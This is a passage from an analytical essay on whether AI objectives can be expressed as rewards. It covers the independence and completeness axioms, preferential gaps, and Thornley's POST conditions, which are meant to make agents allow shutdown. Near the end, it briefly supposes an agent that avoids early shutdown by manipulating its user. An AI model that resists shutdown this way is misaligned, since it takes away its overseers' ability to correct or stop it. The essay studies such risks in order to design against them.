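Other goals can't be expressed as a reward even if the reward can depend on the entire past. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One of them assigns a number to each whole trajectory and ranks policies by the average of that number. This covers every reward function, however much of the past it depends on. The paper shows that it can't express the goal of making something happen with at least a certain probability, when exceeding that probability has no added value.

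Suppose a hospital wants a robot to deliver a drug on time with a probability of at least 0.95. It regards all policies that achieve this as equally good and all others as equally bad. Let an on-time delivery be worth D and a late one L. A policy that succeeds with probability p is then worth

L + p(D − L).

Policies with p = 0.95 and p = 1 must be worth the same, so D must equal L. But then a policy that never delivers on time is also worth the same, though the hospital considers it worse. So no values of D and L fit the hospital's preferences.

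The hospital's goal violates independence. The hospital is indifferent between a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 and one that succeeds with probability 1. But if a fair coin toss decides whether to replace the chosen policy with one that succeeds with probability 0.9, the overall probabilities become 0.925 and 0.95, and the hospital prefers the second. Subramani and colleagues explain why the goal had to violate an axiom. If there are finitely many possible trajectories and the designer judges policies by their lotteries over them, the VNM theorem implies that any complete and transitive ranking that can't be expressed as maximizing expected utility violates independence or continuity.

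Most ways of combining several objectives also cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward ranks policies as a designer with several objectives does, then some fixed weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking. Apart from trivial cases, this means no Markov reward can express lexicographic priority, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximizing whichever objective does worst. The result is a reinforcement learning version of the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining individual preferences into group preferences.

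### Is the goal unreasonable?

Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such examples show that reward functions are too limited or that the goals are unreasonable. They suggest that if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, designers may gain little from anything more expressive than assigning a number to each whole trajectory.

Some goals that no reward can express are clearly flawed. In an example from the 2021 paper that Bowling and colleagues revisit, two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts just one. The policies lead to the same behavior, so no reward can separate them. If the designer worries that the agent might reach that state, the model of the environment should give this some probability, and a reward can then express the preference.

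The hospital's goal also looks like a mistake. Under it, a robot that delivers on time in 94% of cases is no better than one that never does, and there is no reason to go from 95% to 100% even when nothing else would suffer. The hospital probably wants reliable deliveries but also time for the robot to do other work, and stated a target as shorthand. A reward for each on-time delivery and a smaller one for other work would express this. If a regulator closes hospitals whose robots are late too often, the closure is part of the trajectory, and the designer can penalize it.

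But suppose the hospital has a single dose for two patients who need it equally. The robot can give it to the first patient, give it to the second, or toss a coin. If the goal is to maximize the worse-off patient's chance of getting the dose, the robot should toss the coin, because this gives each patient a chance of 0.5 instead of leaving one with none. No assignment of numbers to trajectories can represent this preference. Each trajectory ends with one patient receiving the dose, so the expected value of the coin toss is the average of the two trajectories' values and can't be higher than both. This preference also violates independence, yet it seems better justified than the axiom.

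A defender of the independence axiom can describe the outcomes in more detail. Receiving the dose after a fair coin toss may be a better outcome than receiving it because the robot happened to choose you, and the preference for the coin toss then satisfies the axiom.

The same reply can be made to the Allais paradox, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites as evidence that rewards can't express some attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 0.1, $1 million with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. Both options contain a 0.89 chance of $1 million. If we replace that part of each with nothing, many of the same people prefer the remaining 0.1 chance of $5 million to the 0.11 chance of $1 million. The independence axiom forbids this reversal. But perhaps ending up with nothing is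 worse for someone who has turned down a sure million. If so, it is a different outcome from ending up with nothing in the second choice, and the preferences need not violate independence.

Redescribing outcomes can't be a general solution, though, because if a designer may distinguish outcomes whenever a preference violates an axiom, the axioms no longer rule out any goal. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, and that is a value judgment that consistency can't settle. The fairness of a draw is plausibly such a difference. There is no similar difference between a robot with a 94% success rate and one with a 95% success rate, so there the goal should give way.

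### Values without a common scale

The objections to completeness don't depend on risk. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that writing down a Markov reward function forces a goal to satisfy all the axioms, including completeness. The designer has to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. The three draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Thornley cites Chang and another philosopher, Joseph Raz, to support his claim that preferential gaps are an ordinary part of life.

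Isaiah Berlin similarly thought that no common measure could rank liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this view to AI and argues that designers who combine such values in a weighted sum choose the weights arbitrarily.

An agent has to act when its values conflict, but it can choose between two options without ranking them. Leaving out the weights therefore doesn't just hide the decision, as one might object. *The Specification Trap* itself raises this objection to systems that follow written principles, which must still decide in each case which principle takes priority. Suppose an assistant that plans someone's morning scores a walk at 5 and breakfast with a friend at 4.9. It would give up anything worth less than 0.1 to get her the walk, and would switch to the breakfast if the café improved it by 0.2. An assistant that doesn't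 rank the two must also pick one, but it has no reason to give up anything to get one rather than the other. Weights therefore commit the agent to a rate of exchange between values that its user may not have.

The argument from evolution in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is less convincing. The paper notes that grass and grasshoppers live in different niches and neither is better than the other, and infers that the goals of evolved agents violate completeness. But each organism might still be able to rank its own options, even if nobody can rank one organism against another. The paper adds that organisms need only do well enough to persist, and that this standard allows no complete ordering. But a pass-or-fail standard does give a complete ordering, in which all the options that pass are tied and rank above all those that fail.

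Gaps in an agent's preferences can also be useful when the designer has no view about incomparable values. According to Thornley, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that conditions like POST could help wherever an agent should have preferences within each of several contexts but none between them. For example, an assistant that two employees share could rank plans for each person's project without ranking one person's project against the other's.

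All 17 methods that Subramani and colleagues compare rank every pair of policies, so none can express a gap in an agent's preferences. In the 2021 paper, Alice may leave some policies unranked, but a reward function only has to agree with the comparisons she makes. Like Aumann's single utility function, it adds rankings where she has none.

### Three uses of a theory of agency

Whether violating an axiom is a problem depends on what we want a theory of agency for. We might use it to predict what capable agents will do, to judge what it is rational to do, or to specify what to build. These uses are easy to confuse because they may all involve the same axioms.

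An agent with a preferential gap between short and long trajectories violates the completeness axiom. If the axiom is a prediction about capable agents, a capable agent that keeps this gap is a counterexample. If the axiom is a requirement of rationality, the agent is making a mistake, which doesn't refute the axiom any more than a wrong sum refutes arithmetic. A developer who uses the axiom as a specification has decided to build an agent without gaps, which may be a bad decision even if rationality requires complete preferences.

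Failure to reduce to reward maximization is therefore a problem for anyone who predicts that all capable agents will maximize reward, or who thinks rational agents must do so and wants to build one. It isn't in itself a problem for a designer who only needs the agent to be safe and useful. The correspondence argument, which requires a new theory of agency to agree with the old one about ideal agents, applies only when both theories describe the same agents. A specification for a particular kind of machine doesn't describe all ideal agents, so it can't contradict expected utility theory about them.

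### Axioms as design choices

Thornley calls this third use "constructive decision theory" (a 2009 paper with that title has a different subject). It uses ideas from decision theory, especially its simple formal conditions, to design and train artificial agents. Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey have shown that a few simple conditions can together have surprising consequences, such as expected utility maximization. Thornley looks for conditions that together imply an agent will allow shutdown.

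Developers could instead try to make agents want what people want, or make them averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley considers these the first two lines of defense and POST a third, in case they fail. The first two depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user has resisted shutdown, but one that does such good work that she decides to keep it running has not. An agent has to know a lot about people to tell these cases apart. Under a behavioral version of transitivity, by contrast, an agent that always chooses X over Y and Y over Z also always chooses X over Z. Developers can test this without knowing anything about what people want, and Thornley expects conditions this simple to be easier to instill.

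On this approach, a designer can accept an agent that philosophers would call irrational. Gustafsson considers it irrational to avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, but Thornley replies that this "matters little" if developers can train agents to do it. A designer can keep transitivity because circular preferences would waste the user's money, and drop completeness because complete preferences give the agent reasons to influence its own shutdown.

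Dropping an axiom may still make the agent harder to train. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize the most expressive kinds of objective in general. One such kind may need a separate reward function for every possible transition, or 400 for an environment with only 10 states and 4 actions. More practical alternatives also have limits. Temporal logic specifies a task by a statement that is either true or false of each trajectory. It can require a robot to visit every room eventually, but in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies from best to worst, because it assigns only two scores.

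Learning the objective from people also requires a choice of axioms. Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms for learning objectives fit a single Markov reward to people's feedback, so they will misrepresent any goals that don't have that form.

### What a designer still has to predict

Training may not produce the agent that a specification describes, and the agent may later change. Thornley therefore argues that POST is not only possible but also trainable and maintainable. An agent that sticks to its plans avoids the threat of money pumps, which removes one reason for it to change. Whether the gaps in its preferences will survive depends on what happens to the agent, so it can't be determined from the specification or a theory of rationality.

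Arguments about rationality can still be evidence about whether an agent will keep violating an axiom. If an agent often loses something because of a violation, further training may remove the violation. That may matter even to a designer who doesn't care whether the agent is irrational.

Thornley's own argument relies on such predictions. He expects competent agents to satisfy ILPACS, the condition against costly shifts of probability, partly because training discourages waste. But the same training pressure could replace the agent's preferential gaps with preferences whenever the gaps reduce its reward. The gaps don't reduce reward under DReST, but they would under a later reward that favored longer trajectories.
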